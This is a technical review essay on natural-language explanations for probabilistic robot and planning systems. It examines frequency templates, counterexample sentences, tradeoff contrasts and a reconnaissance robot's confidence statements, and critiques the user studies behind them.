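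The 2009 paper that introduced the template warns that the frequency is not a probability, but a page later it describes the blanks as holding scenarios and "their probabilities". *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2011) changed that word to "frequencies" but kept "likely" in the template's fixed text, so "likely" appears whether the number is 0.1 or 12.71.

The comparison at the end of the sentence can also mislead. The program writes "higher than any other action" only when the frequency is at least twice the next highest. For a smaller lead, it writes "as high as any other action". So if the recommended pair of courses scored 0.86 and the runner-up 0.45, the student would read a sentence that suggests a tie.

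### Which sentences are enough

Frequencies let the program prove that the chosen action is better than every other. An MDP of this kind gives rewards, which are points for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected total. That total is the sum of each scenario's frequency times its reward, $\sum_i \lambda_i r_i$. Probabilities of ever reaching a scenario can't replace the frequencies in this sum when the planner can collect a reward more than once. Each template states one frequency and so accounts for one term of the sum, which lets the program work out how many terms the proof needs.

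Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if its terms alone prove that the action is best, and minimal if no smaller set would do. The program builds one as follows:

1. It finds the scenario that goes with each value of each reward variable, and computes how often the best policy visits it.
2. It computes the value of every other action, on the assumption that the planner takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards.
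3. It ranks the terms by what each one adds to the proof, which is $\lambda_i (r_i - r_{\min})$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the reward variable can take.
4. It includes terms from the top of the ranking until the value it can guarantee exceeds the value of the best alternative.

The guaranteed value of an explanation $E$ is

$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}.$$

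Every scenario left out of the explanation counts as if it earned the worst possible reward.

Suppose the course planner gave 10 points for completing six courses and 5 for covering three areas, with nothing for falling short. If the recommended pair has frequencies of 0.86 and 0.90 for these two goals, its value is 8.6 + 4.5 = 13.1. If the next best pair is worth 8, the program needs only the sentence about the six courses, because the 8.6 points from that goal already exceed 8. If the next best pair is worth 12, the program needs both sentences.

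The worst-case rule matters most when there are penalties. Suppose failing out of the programme carries a penalty of 20 points and happens with frequency 0.05. If the explanation didn't mention failing out, the rule would require assuming that the student fails for certain. The sentence giving the 0.95 frequency of not failing out therefore becomes the most valuable one and goes first. Software that listed only attractive outcomes could not meet the standard.

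The explanations are short. The course model has four possible terms, and of 182 starting states, 134 needed only one term and the other 48 needed two. The hand-washing model has 19 possible terms, and none of 382 random starting states needed more than six. Explanations were generally longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best, so length is a rough sign of how close the two actions are. With the policy already computed, the program took about one second for the course model, which has 117.4 million states, and four seconds for the hand-washing model.

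A student could not check the proof from the sentences, because they contain neither the rewards nor the value of the second-best action. The sufficiency condition mainly serves the designer debugging the model, as Khan and colleagues say, and the minimality condition serves the user. The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities and rewards are correct. Khan's thesis, *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, addresses this limit with a method for correcting the model. If an expert rejects an explanation, the method treats the rejection as a sign that the model is wrong and adjusts the model's parameters until the policy agrees with the expert.

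### What the students thought

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo five recommendations each, three with computed explanations and two with explanations by human advisors. That gave 111 ratings of the computed ones:

| Response to a computed explanation | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Understood it without further information | 59% |
| Believed it was accurate | 76% |
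| Said that it gave extra information that helped in deciding | 71% |
| Wanted information beyond what it contained | 69% |
| Disagreed with the recommendation at first | 23% (26 ratings) |

In 9 of those 26 cases, the explanation changed the student's mind. Most of the other disagreements were about things the model did not include, such as the student's interests, so no explanation of its reasoning could have helped.

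These results are students' opinions of the explanations. The study didn't test whether students understood what "0.86 times" meant, or whether the nine who changed their minds were right to do so. A persuasive explanation of a bad model could have scored just as well. The requests for more information are better evidence because they show what readers still wanted to know: the frequencies for other courses, the source of the transition probabilities (records of some 14,000 students) and, in a few cases, the sample size.

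When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% of the students chose the advisor's and the computed explanation together, 32% chose the advisor's alone, and 11% chose the computed one alone. Most found the advisors' explanations easier to understand, probably because the computed ones contained text like "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final".

### An argument without numbers

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith (2011), at the University of Kentucky, thought explicit probabilities were the most troublesome part of existing explanations, and guessed that people are uncomfortable with the idea of a preordained chance of success. Their program, described in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, produces a paragraph of ordinary English that argues for one course of action. They chose its content by a "most convincing" rule, in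 contrast to the "most coverage" rule they attribute to Khan and colleagues.

For one of the explanation's two main parts, the program looks two steps ahead. For each possible later course, it compares the value of taking that course after the recommended one with the value of taking it after each alternative. In the paper's example, no alternative leaves the student better placed for Software Engineering or Discrete Mathematics, so the program prints that the recommended programming course "will best prepare" the student for those two. For Algorithm Design, one alternative is better. The program prints that the recommended course "will prepare" the student for it and doesn't mention the better alternative, so a student would have to notice the missing "best" to realize that there is one.

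The second strand uses records of 955 past students. In a worked example, 300 of 650 students (46%) got a good grade in the recommended course. The share was 65% among those who had done well in introductory programming and 67% among those who had done well in calculus. The student reads only that they are "more likely" to do well in the recommended course if they did well in either of the other two. The same wording would apply to a rise from 46% to 47%. The program also looks specifically for conditions that raise the chance of a good grade, so a student whose record contains one good sign and three bad ones would hear about the good one.

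Dodson and colleagues use a verbal scale for the probabilities of state changes in the model: "very likely" above 0.8, "likely" above 0.5, "unlikely" below 0.5 and "very unlikely" below 0.2. They knew that people attach very different numbers to these words, but relied on evidence that people agree much more on their order. This is reasonable if the user only has to rank courses. The scale doesn't help someone decide whether 0.55 is good enough, since its "likely" starts well below the IPCC's 66%.

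The 2011 paper proposes a user study but doesn't report one. *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, by Mattei, Dodson and colleagues, reports a later survey in which 65 students in computing courses, 130 students in psychology courses and 10 advisors saw the program's advice for two fictional students. About three quarters of the computing group and 80% of the psychology group said past students' results, or preparation for later courses, mattered in their own decisions. This suggests that the program gives reasons students recognise, but it isn't evidence that they rely on the program the right amount.

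Students also wanted to know how long they would take to graduate, so the developers added a sentence telling them that past students took a given course and reached the user's goal "in four or fewer semesters". This is the closest the Kentucky system comes to giving a goal probability. The sentence includes a goal and a time limit, and lacks only the proportion of past students who reached the goal in that time, which could be nine in ten or one in ten.

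### What the robot gave up

However well a planner words a goal probability, it can leave out why the planner chose one plan over another. Suppose two routes both deliver the parcel with probability 0.94. One takes four minutes and goes through patients' rooms, and the other takes nine minutes and keeps to public corridors. The planner chooses between them by weighing speed against disturbance, but the operator hears "94%" either way.

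Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, built explanations for this kind of choice. Their robot minimises a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, with weights that represent someone's priorities. The program first states the chosen policy's value on each objective, with travel time in minutes. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts places instead, for example "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2". For collisions it again gives an expected count, such as 0.8. That count could come from one stretch with an 80% chance of a collision, or from two independent stretches with a 40% chance each, which would make the chance of at least one collision 64%.

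The explanation then contrasts the robot's plan with an alternative, using a template that starts "I could". The template names an improvement on one objective, shows the alternative route on a map, states what would get worse, and ends with the robot's judgement that the gain is not worth the loss. In the paper's example, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions.

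To find the alternatives, the program takes each objective in turn and solves the planning problem again, requiring the new policy to do better on that objective by at least a set amount. It looks for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy improves on them in one respect without being worse in another, so that the robot's choice is not compared with a needlessly poor one. The user learns nothing from a route that is only three seconds faster, so the program aims for a larger improvement and accepts a smaller one if it must. If no policy does better on some objective, the explanation states that the current value is already the best possible.

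Sukkerd and colleagues tested this with 106 people recruited online and analysed the responses of 99. Each participant received a price list, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and had to apply it as if it were their own preference. They then saw three delivery plans and judged whether each was the best available by those prices. Half of the plans in the study were the best available, and the rest came from a robot with different priorities. The 49 people in the control group saw each plan's route and its values on all three objectives. The 50 in the other group also saw one to three rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

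The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper glosses this as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which overstates it, since odds are not probabilities. Its regression coefficients imply these chances of a correct judgement for a typical participant on a typical question:

| | Values only | Values and rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|
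| Plan fits the user's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Plan does not fit | 44% | 75% |

Confidence also rose, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4 (a standardised effect of 0.43). A combined score that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones rose by 1.72 on a scale from −4 to 4 (a standardised effect of 0.62).

The 44% is worse than guessing. The control group, who saw a plan with all its values but nothing to compare it with, tended to accept plans that didn't suit them, and were at least as confident about those plans as about suitable ones. This supports the objection and goes further, because they had three relevant figures and still often missed what the robot had traded away. A single goal probability would presumably do no better, although the experiment didn't test one.

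Some of the gain may have come from arithmetic rather than from understanding the robot's reasoning. When a plan was wrong for the user, one of the alternatives shown could be cheaper by the user's own price list, and a participant could find it by adding up the costs with a calculator. Operators usually can't do the same, because they rarely have their priorities priced in dollars per second. Contrastive explanations also require the reader to keep two policies in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, a user study of explanations of what a policy will do, found that complete explanations generally worked better than contrastive ones under some conditions.

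A designer can answer part of the objection without a contrast by including the other concerns in the goal event, as in "delivered within ten minutes without entering a patient's room". This works for firm limits, but it can't express that the operator would accept entering one room to save five minutes. A low probability also doesn't show which condition made it low.

Sukkerd and colleagues' method can't explain tradeoffs in the probability of reaching a goal, which may be the ones an operator most wants explained. For missions with a goal, their equations allow only alternatives that reach it with probability 1. Both of the parcel robot's routes sometimes strand it, so neither could appear in an explanation, and the program could not print "I could raise the chance of delivery from 90% to 94% by using the awkward door". To print that, the program would have to treat the goal probability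 as another objective, and somebody would have to set its weight.

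## A warehouse robot plan that breaks a probability limit, explained in sentences

Operators often care as much about what a robot must avoid as about its goal. An operator might require that "the robot enters the human zone with probability at most 0.3", and a model checker can check whether the robot's plan meets this limit. If it doesn't, the operator will want to know how the plan breaks it. Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018) explain this in short English sentences in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*.

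The plan leaves some choices of action open, and the limit applies to every policy the plan allows. One policy with a probability above 0.3 is enough to show a violation, even if the robot would never follow that policy.

Feng and colleagues use a warehouse with nine cells:

| 1 (charging station) | 2 | 3 (delivery area) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 (pick-up area) | 9 (human zone) |

The robot starts in cell 1, has to fetch parts from cell 8 and take them to cell 3, and stops if it enters cell 9. In cell 1 it can move east or south. If it chooses south, it reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9 but ends up in cell 2 with probability 0.1, for example because it misperceives its surroundings.

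### Why one bad path is not enough

If the robot were never allowed to enter the human zone, a single run that ends there would prove a violation. With a limit of 0.3 on the probability of entering, the same run proves only that the probability is above zero.

Suppose the robot's later moves also succeed with probability 0.9. A failed move north or south puts the robot one cell too far east, and a failed move east leaves it stuck. The most likely path into the human zone is then 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, in which the robot slips east while trying to go north from the pick-up area. This path has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.073, which is far below the limit.

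A counterexample therefore has to combine enough paths for their total probability to exceed 0.3. If the robot doesn't slip in cell 8, it reaches cell 5, and a policy that sends it south again gives it another chance to slip. With these probabilities, a counterexample needs at least eight paths, which differ only in how often the robot travels between cells 5 and 8. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) describes this as a general difficulty, since the sets of paths are often infinite and many of the paths are very improbable or nearly identical. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2014) write in *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification* that even the smallest sufficient set can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

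A critical subsystem is a part of the model used instead of a list of paths to show that the plan breaks the limit. It keeps only some of the states and transitions, with their probabilities unchanged, but its probability of reaching the forbidden state still exceeds the limit. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (2021) points out that removing transitions can't raise that probability, so if the part breaks the limit, the whole model does too. In the warehouse, cells 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 are enough, giving a probability of 0.43 with the illustrative probabilities.

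A critical subsystem can be too large to read. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2012), in *Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, computed the smallest ones for several network protocols. For a protocol for anonymous web browsing, 72 of the model's 68,740 states were enough to break a probability limit of 0.09, but a protocol that elects a leader among computers needed at least 1,953 of 3,902 states to break a limit of 0.5.

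### Choosing the fewest sentences

Feng and colleagues therefore minimise the number of sentences instead of the number of states. Their template is "The robot [action] when [proposition]". The proposition is a label that the designer has attached to one or more states, such as "in charging station", or a combination of labels. They define three properties of an explanation:

- It is sound if each sentence matches the robot's behaviour in at least one state of the counterexample.
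- It is complete if exactly one sentence describes the robot's action in each state of the counterexample.
- It is minimal if no explanation with fewer sentences would do.

A mixed-integer linear program finds the subsystem and its sentences together. Such a program minimises a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For each state $s$, the variable $p_s$ stands for the probability of reaching the human zone from $s$ within the subsystem. The variable $\theta_{s,a}$ is 1 if the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The variable $\mu_{a,\ell}$ is 1 if the explanation includes the sentence that pairs action $a$ with label $\ell$. The program minimises the sum of the $\mu$ variables under five constraints:

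1. $p_{s_0} > \lambda$. From the starting state $s_0$, the probability must exceed the limit $\lambda$, here 0.3.
2. $p_s = 1$ for every forbidden state. A robot in the human zone has already entered it.
3. $p_s \le (1-\theta_{s,a}) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,p_{s'}$ for every other state and action. If the policy chooses $a$, the bracket is 0 and $p_s$ can't exceed the weighted average over the next states. If it doesn't, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect.
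4. $p_s \le \sum_a \theta_{s,a}$ for every other state. A state can contribute to the violation only if the policy chooses an action there.
5. $\theta_{s,a} \le \sum_{\ell} \mu_{a,\ell}$, where the sum covers the labels that are true in $s$. Every chosen action needs at least one sentence that describes it.

For the action south in cell 1, the third constraint is $p_1 \le (1-\theta_{1,\text{south}}) + 0.1\,p_2 + 0.9\,p_4$. The example needs nine probability variables, 11 action variables and 60 sentence variables (one for each pairing of five actions with 12 labels).

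A direct description of the counterexample takes six sentences, one per cell. The optimised version takes four, because "north of pick-up area" is true in three cells where the robot moves south:

| Cell | The robot ... | Condition in the first version | Condition in the shortest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves south | in charging station | north of pick-up area |
| 4 | moves south | south of charging station | north of pick-up area |
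| 5 | moves south | north of pick-up area | north of pick-up area |
| 7 | moves east | west of pick-up area | west of pick-up area |
| 8 | moves north | in pick-up area | in pick-up area |
| 9 | stops | in human zone | in human zone |

(Constraint 5 applies only outside the forbidden state, so the program as printed would not ask for the sentence about cell 9. The definition of completeness does.)

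The program doesn't put the sentences in order, so a second procedure orders them by following the robot from its starting cell. It takes a cell from the front of a queue, adds that cell's sentence to a list unless it is already there, and puts the cell's possible successors at the back of the queue. The sentence about moving south therefore comes first, followed by those about moving east, moving north and stopping. As printed, the procedure keeps no record of the cells it has visited, so it would never finish on a counterexample in which the robot can return to an earlier cell. A programmer could easily fix this.

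Feng and colleagues also tried larger maps, with a limit of 0.1 and a magnetic field that makes some moves unreliable. They compared their program with their own implementation of the 2014 method by Wimmer and colleagues, which minimises the number of states and writes no sentences:

| Map | States in the model | Fewest-states method | Fewest-sentences method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 9 states, 0.11 s | 9 states, 3 sentences, 1.39 s |
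| 20 × 20 | 400 | 19 states, 24.86 s | 39 states, 3 sentences, 4.43 s |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | No result in an hour | 29 states, 3 sentences, 1.54 s |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | No result in an hour | 79 states, 3 sentences, 17.45 s |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | No result in an hour | 99 states, 3 sentences, 32.33 s |

The explanation stays at three sentences as the map grows, but each sentence covers more of the robot's behaviour. On the largest map, the three sentences describe 99 states. Using fewer sentences can also make the counterexample larger. On the 20 × 20 map, it has 39 states when 19 would have been enough.

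### What an operator can check

An operator can follow the four sentences on the nine-cell map, but they don't explain how the robot gets into the human zone. None of them describes a move into cell 9. Cell 9 borders only cells 6 and 8, and cell 6 isn't in the counterexample, so the robot must enter from cell 8 when its move north goes wrong. The template has a blank for the intended action but not for a slip, so the explanation omits the event that causes the violation.

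The explanation also omits every probability, so an operator can't check that the total exceeds 0.3 or tell whether it is 0.31 or 0.9. The program doesn't calculate the exact figure either. Constraint 3 only sets an upper bound on each $p_s$, so the value for the starting state could be any number above the limit that the constraints allow. Wimmer and colleagues obtain the subsystem's actual probability by adding a small bonus for a higher probability to the quantity they minimise. Feng and colleagues leave this bonus out, but their software could still calculate the probability by fixing the policy it found and solving the ordinary equations.

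The sentences can also describe moves that the robot doesn't make. Feng and colleagues say that an explanation over-approximates the robot's behaviour, because the robot needn't take the stated action everywhere the label is true. Cell 1 has the label "north of pick-up area" although it is in a different column from the pick-up area, so cells 2, 3 and 6 presumably have it too. An operator who took the first sentence literally would expect the robot to move south from cell 6 into the human zone. With the illustrative probabilities, and with slips off the edge of the map counted as harmless, this literal reading gives a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for the six-cell counterexample.

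A reader could also misread the sentences as a description of what the robot will do. In this counterexample, the robot goes south from cell 5 to the pick-up area, then north back to cell 5, and repeats this until it slips, which no sensible delivery plan would do. The model's states record only the robot's cell, so a policy with one action per cell can't send the robot south from cell 5 before it has the parts and north afterwards.

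The requirement has no time limit, which makes the shuttling more dangerous. With the illustrative probabilities, the robot has a 0.081 probability of slipping into the human zone the first time it leaves the pick-up area. Repeated trips raise the total to 0.43. If engineers reduced the failure rate of each move from 10% to 1%, the total would rise to 0.49, because the robot would be more likely to reach the loop and would still eventually slip out of it.

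Feng and colleagues tested how fast their program runs but didn't test its sentences on people, so their claim that sentences are easier to interpret than a diagram of states is plausible but unproven. Sukkerd and colleagues, by contrast, measured whether their explanations helped people judge a plan correctly. A similar test here could ask operators where the robot enters the human zone and which change to the plan would prevent it. The four sentences alone give little help with either question.

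### A parked robot that appears to break the limit

The five constraints also seem to allow false counterexamples. The equations for the robot that shuttles between the lift lobby and the stairwell have the same weakness, since any probability satisfies them. Suppose the plan also let the robot stop in the charging station. Constraint 3 for that action would be $p_1 \le p_1$, which holds even if $p_1$ is 1. The program could then report a violation with a single sentence, "The robot stops when in charging station", although a parked robot never enters the human zone. Because the program minimizes the number of sentences, it would return this false explanation instead of the correct one, which has four.

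Wimmer and colleagues describe the problem in their 2014 paper and solve it by giving a number to each state from which some policy could avoid the target forever. The chosen action in such a state must be able to lead to a state with a higher number, or to one from which no policy can avoid the target forever. A closed loop can't meet this condition, because the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round. They state that these extra constraints "are not optional" for MDPs. Their 2012 program for MDPs lacked them, and they offered similar constraints only to speed up the search.

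Feng and colleagues cite the 2014 paper, but their program has no such constraints. In their appendix proof, they argue for minimality, soundness and completeness without mentioning loops. Judging by the variable counts they report, their implementation of the older method probably lacked the constraints too. On the three largest maps, it has exactly one real-valued variable per state, which leaves none for the numbering.

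The nine-cell counterexample is genuine, since cell 8 does lead to cell 9. For the larger maps, a model checker can test a counterexample by fixing the policy that the program returned and computing the probability that the robot enters the human zone. The counterexample is false if that probability is at or below the limit.

### Proving that a plan keeps to the limit

When a plan meets an "at most" limit, a small part of the model is not enough to prove it. If six cells gave a probability of 0.2, the rest of the warehouse might still add another 0.2. The proof has to account for every policy the plan allows and every state those policies can reach.

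*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) illustrates the work involved with a model of a drone that has to find objects and deposit them within a time limit. The model has about 116 million states. PRISM took 488 seconds to build it and between 298 and 813 seconds to check each property. The probability of completing the mission was between 0.6787 and 0.7610, depending on choices that the model leaves open. The certificates discussed earlier make such a result easier to verify, but they need a number for every state.

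Proving that a robot will probably reach its goal is easier than proving that it will probably stay out of the human zone, because the second proof needs the whole model. To support a claim that it will reach its goal with probability at least 0.9, a planner needs only a short witness, which is a set of successful behaviours whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. On the parcel robot's short route, the first attempt and one retry already give 0.92, so nobody has to examine what happens after a second failure.

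This advantage depends on whether the claim is about one policy or all of them. In the experiments in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019), witnesses could stay small for claims that some policy reaches the goal with a given probability. For claims that every policy does, the witnesses grew towards the size of the entire model as the claimed probability approached the true minimum.

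### Commands, plays and rules in plain language

*High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2013) presents counterexamples in terms familiar to the engineer who built the model. Its method finds the smallest set of commands in the model's source code that breaks the probability limit on its own. The engineer has to change at least one of these commands to repair the model. The method can also remove command outcomes that aren't needed to break the limit. Applied to the six warehouse cells, it would have to keep the slip from the pick-up area into the human zone, together with its probability. Feng and colleagues' template could include the same information if it had a blank for what goes wrong.

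In *Human-interpretable diagnostic information for robotic planning systems*, Feng, Humphrey and colleagues (2016) describe a counterexample for a drone mission as a sequence of "plays", which represent the mission's high-level objectives. This probably suits operators who plan missions in those terms, since they can see which part of the mission to change.

More recent work has mostly extended the mathematics or used language for a different step. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* covers several requirements at once, such as a limit on hazards and a minimum chance of success. Its results are in mathematical form, so an operator would still need someone to translate them.

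Research on natural language for robots has mainly turned human instructions into commands, according to the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) also takes language as input. Its system, ProMis, uses a language model to write flight rules in formal logic, then calculates how likely a drone is to satisfy them, given uncertain maps and sensors. The paper suggests that the results could help people grant clearance for a flight or explain a problem with it, and proposes that the operator and the language model could revise the mission's definition together. The operator would have to check the formal rule as well as the probability, because if the rule were mistranslated, the system would correctly calculate the probability of the wrong event.

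## A reconnaissance robot that states its confidence

The templates described so far have no place to state doubt about the current situation, because they were written for planners whose model treats the current state as fully observable. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) wrote templates for a POMDP robot, which has to estimate its state from unreliable sensors. They tested whether sentences such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment" helped people decide when to follow the robot.

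In the simulation, a person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, with a camera that can detect gunmen, a microphone that can pick up conversations, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to wear protective gear. Putting the gear on takes 30 seconds, and so does taking it off. If the person enters a dangerous building without the gear, they die, and the team has to search the whole town again.

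The consequences of a mistake are deliberately serious. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*, cite evidence that people follow even an incompetent robot when little is at stake, in which case their behaviour would be useless as a measure of trust. They also chose not to colour buildings red or green on the map, so that people would depend on the robot's messages.

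### From sensor readings to a sentence

The robot runs on PsychSim, a framework for simulating agents that plan under uncertainty and form beliefs about each other. After each scan, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about whether the building is safe.

Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose half the buildings contain gunmen and there are no other dangers. In the robot's model, the camera misses gunmen 10% of the time and never reports gunmen who aren't there. The microphone picks up a suspicious conversation in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of those without. If the camera detects nobody and the conversation is friendly, the robot's belief that the building is safe is

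$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} = 0.976.$$

If the camera detects nobody but the conversation is suspicious, the belief is only 0.714.

The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses the declaration with the highest expected reward. The reward rises with the number of buildings searched and the person's health, and falls with the time spent. If the designer gives time more weight, the robot declares doubtful buildings safe more readily, even though its beliefs are the same.

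PsychSim has six kinds of template, each of which exposes one part of this model:

| Part of the POMDP | What the sentence gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The robot's verdict | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| States | Its belief that the verdict is true | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Transition probabilities | The probability of an outcome | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured", if the person enters without gear |
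| Observations | What the sensors detected | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation probabilities | A sensor's error rate, according to the model | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Rewards | What a choice means for the robot's goals | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

### Confidence in a belief and the probability of an outcome

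The 67% and the 33% in the table look like two ways of giving the same information, but the robot calculates them differently. A companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the formulas. The confidence is simply $b(\text{safe})$, the robot's belief that the building is safe. The probability of injury is

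$$\sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear}),$$

which averages over the possible states of the building. The two figures add up to 100% only if a dangerous building injures everyone who enters without gear. If it injured half of them, the probability of injury would be 16.5% and the confidence would still be 67%. Wearing the gear also reduces the probability of injury without changing the robot's belief about the building.

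The probability of injury is closer to a goal probability because it depends on what someone does next. Neither figure is the probability of completing the mission. If the robot declared eight buildings safe with 97.6% confidence each, and any errors were independent, it would have only an 82% chance of being right about all eight.

The confidence statement is also easier to misread. A confidence of 78% means a 22% chance of danger after "I think the place is safe" but a 78% chance after "I think the place is dangerous", so an operator who catches only the number can't tell which is meant. An earlier version of the template avoided this problem. Its example in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) is "There is a 67% probability that dangerous chemicals are present in this building."

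Someone deciding whether to wear the gear can use the probability of injury directly. If a death delays the team by ten minutes and putting on the gear takes one minute, the gear is worth wearing whenever the probability of dying without it is above 10%. A 33% probability is well above that threshold, although the same risk stated as "safe, 67% confident" might sound reassuring. The experiment tested only the confidence statement, so it can't show whether people would have made better decisions with the probability of injury.

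Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that probability and confidence are generally different concepts, and that they used probability to approximate confidence. A belief of 0.71 could come from two readings or twenty, and the percentage doesn't show how much another scan might change it.

### What people did with a faulty robot

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the results of 140 who completed the study. Only one was on active military service. Each person worked with one of six robots for three missions and filled in a questionnaire after each mission.

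The six robots differed in ability and in what they reported. Three were always right, while the other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. At each level of ability, one robot gave only its verdict, one added its confidence, and one added what each sensor had detected. Wang and colleagues put the faulty robots' error rate at 16.7%.

With the faulty robot, the average results were:

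| | Confidence statements | Sensor observations | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| Correct decisions about the gear | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased mission success, correct decisions and trust compared with the verdict alone. Neither significantly changed how often people followed the robot, and the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other.

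Someone who always followed the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdict did worse than that, and people who also heard its confidence did better. The second group must therefore have ignored the robot mostly when it was wrong.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how often they did so. Let $c$ be the share of correct decisions, $f$ the share of recommendations followed, $w$ the share of recommendations that were wrong, and $x$ the share that were wrong and that people ignored. A person decides correctly by following a right recommendation or ignoring a wrong one, so $c = f - (w - x) + x$, which gives

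$$x = \frac{c - f + w}{2}.$$

With confidence statements, $x$ is 0.12, so people ignored about 72% of the robot's wrong recommendations and only 4% of its right ones. With the verdict alone, they ignored about 43% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones. (These are approximations, because people who died searched some buildings again and may have met a different share of errors.)

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. People followed it 93.4% of the time when it gave only its verdict and 87.8% of the time when it added its confidence. That gap could be chance, but it could also mean that low stated confidence sometimes discouraged people from following a correct verdict.

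The comparison between explanations and no explanation has two weaknesses. According to the companion paper, people who heard only a verdict took part in the first round of the experiment, and those who got confidence statements or observations from all three sensors took part in the second, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The companion paper also reports that everyone excluded for incomplete data had worked with robots that gave explanations. If people who were doing badly were more likely to drop out, explanations would seem more helpful than they were.

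Dropouts alone can't explain the result, though. The researchers assigned 25 people to each robot in the second round, and later counted 23 in the analysis for the faulty robot with confidence statements. If both missing people had failed all three missions, the 25 would still have completed about 89% of their missions.

### Was the trust deserved?

When the robots stated their confidence, the faulty robot's trust rating (6.15) was almost as high as the perfect robot's (6.18), even though the faulty robot was wrong one time in six.

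Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a problem, since they wanted people to know when to trust the robot, not to trust a faulty one more. They cite an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people learned beforehand why an automated system might make mistakes. That explanation raised trust but was more or less an excuse, because it didn't help anyone spot a particular mistake. The scouting robot's confidence statements did help people spot mistakes, so Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because it had become more useful.

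*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) supports this reply with a follow-up analysis of 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. In the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with how often people made the right decision (0.538) than with how often they followed the robot (0.275). People who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one trusted the robot most. Those who had followed the wrong recommendation trusted the robot less, even if they kept following it.

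This analysis pools people who got useful explanations with people who didn't, so explanations could have raised both trust and correct decisions without one causing the other. People's trust was still unlikely to be blind, because those who simply did what the robot recommended were not the ones who trusted it most.

The reply is convincing for a person who hears the confidence statement before every decision. Participants rated, among other things, whether the robot was capable of its job, and a robot that signals its doubtful verdicts is more capable in that sense. But a commander might take the same high rating as a reason to let the robot clear buildings with nobody checking its confidence, and one verdict in six would then be wrong. The rating doesn't distinguish between these uses, whereas a record of which recommendations people followed would.

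### The broken camera behind the number

The confidence statement worked in this experiment because the robot had a microphone as well as a camera for detecting gunmen. When the camera missed them, the microphone could still pick up a suspicious conversation. The conflicting evidence lowered the robot's confidence in its mistaken conclusion, which gave the person a reason to wear the gear.

The illustrative numbers show what the robot's confidence is worth once its camera stops detecting gunmen altogether. The robot still calculates as if the camera missed only 10% of them:

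| Sensor readings | Robot's confidence that the building is safe | Actual probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects nobody, conversation is friendly | 98% | 80% |
| Camera detects nobody, conversation is suspicious | 71% | 20% |

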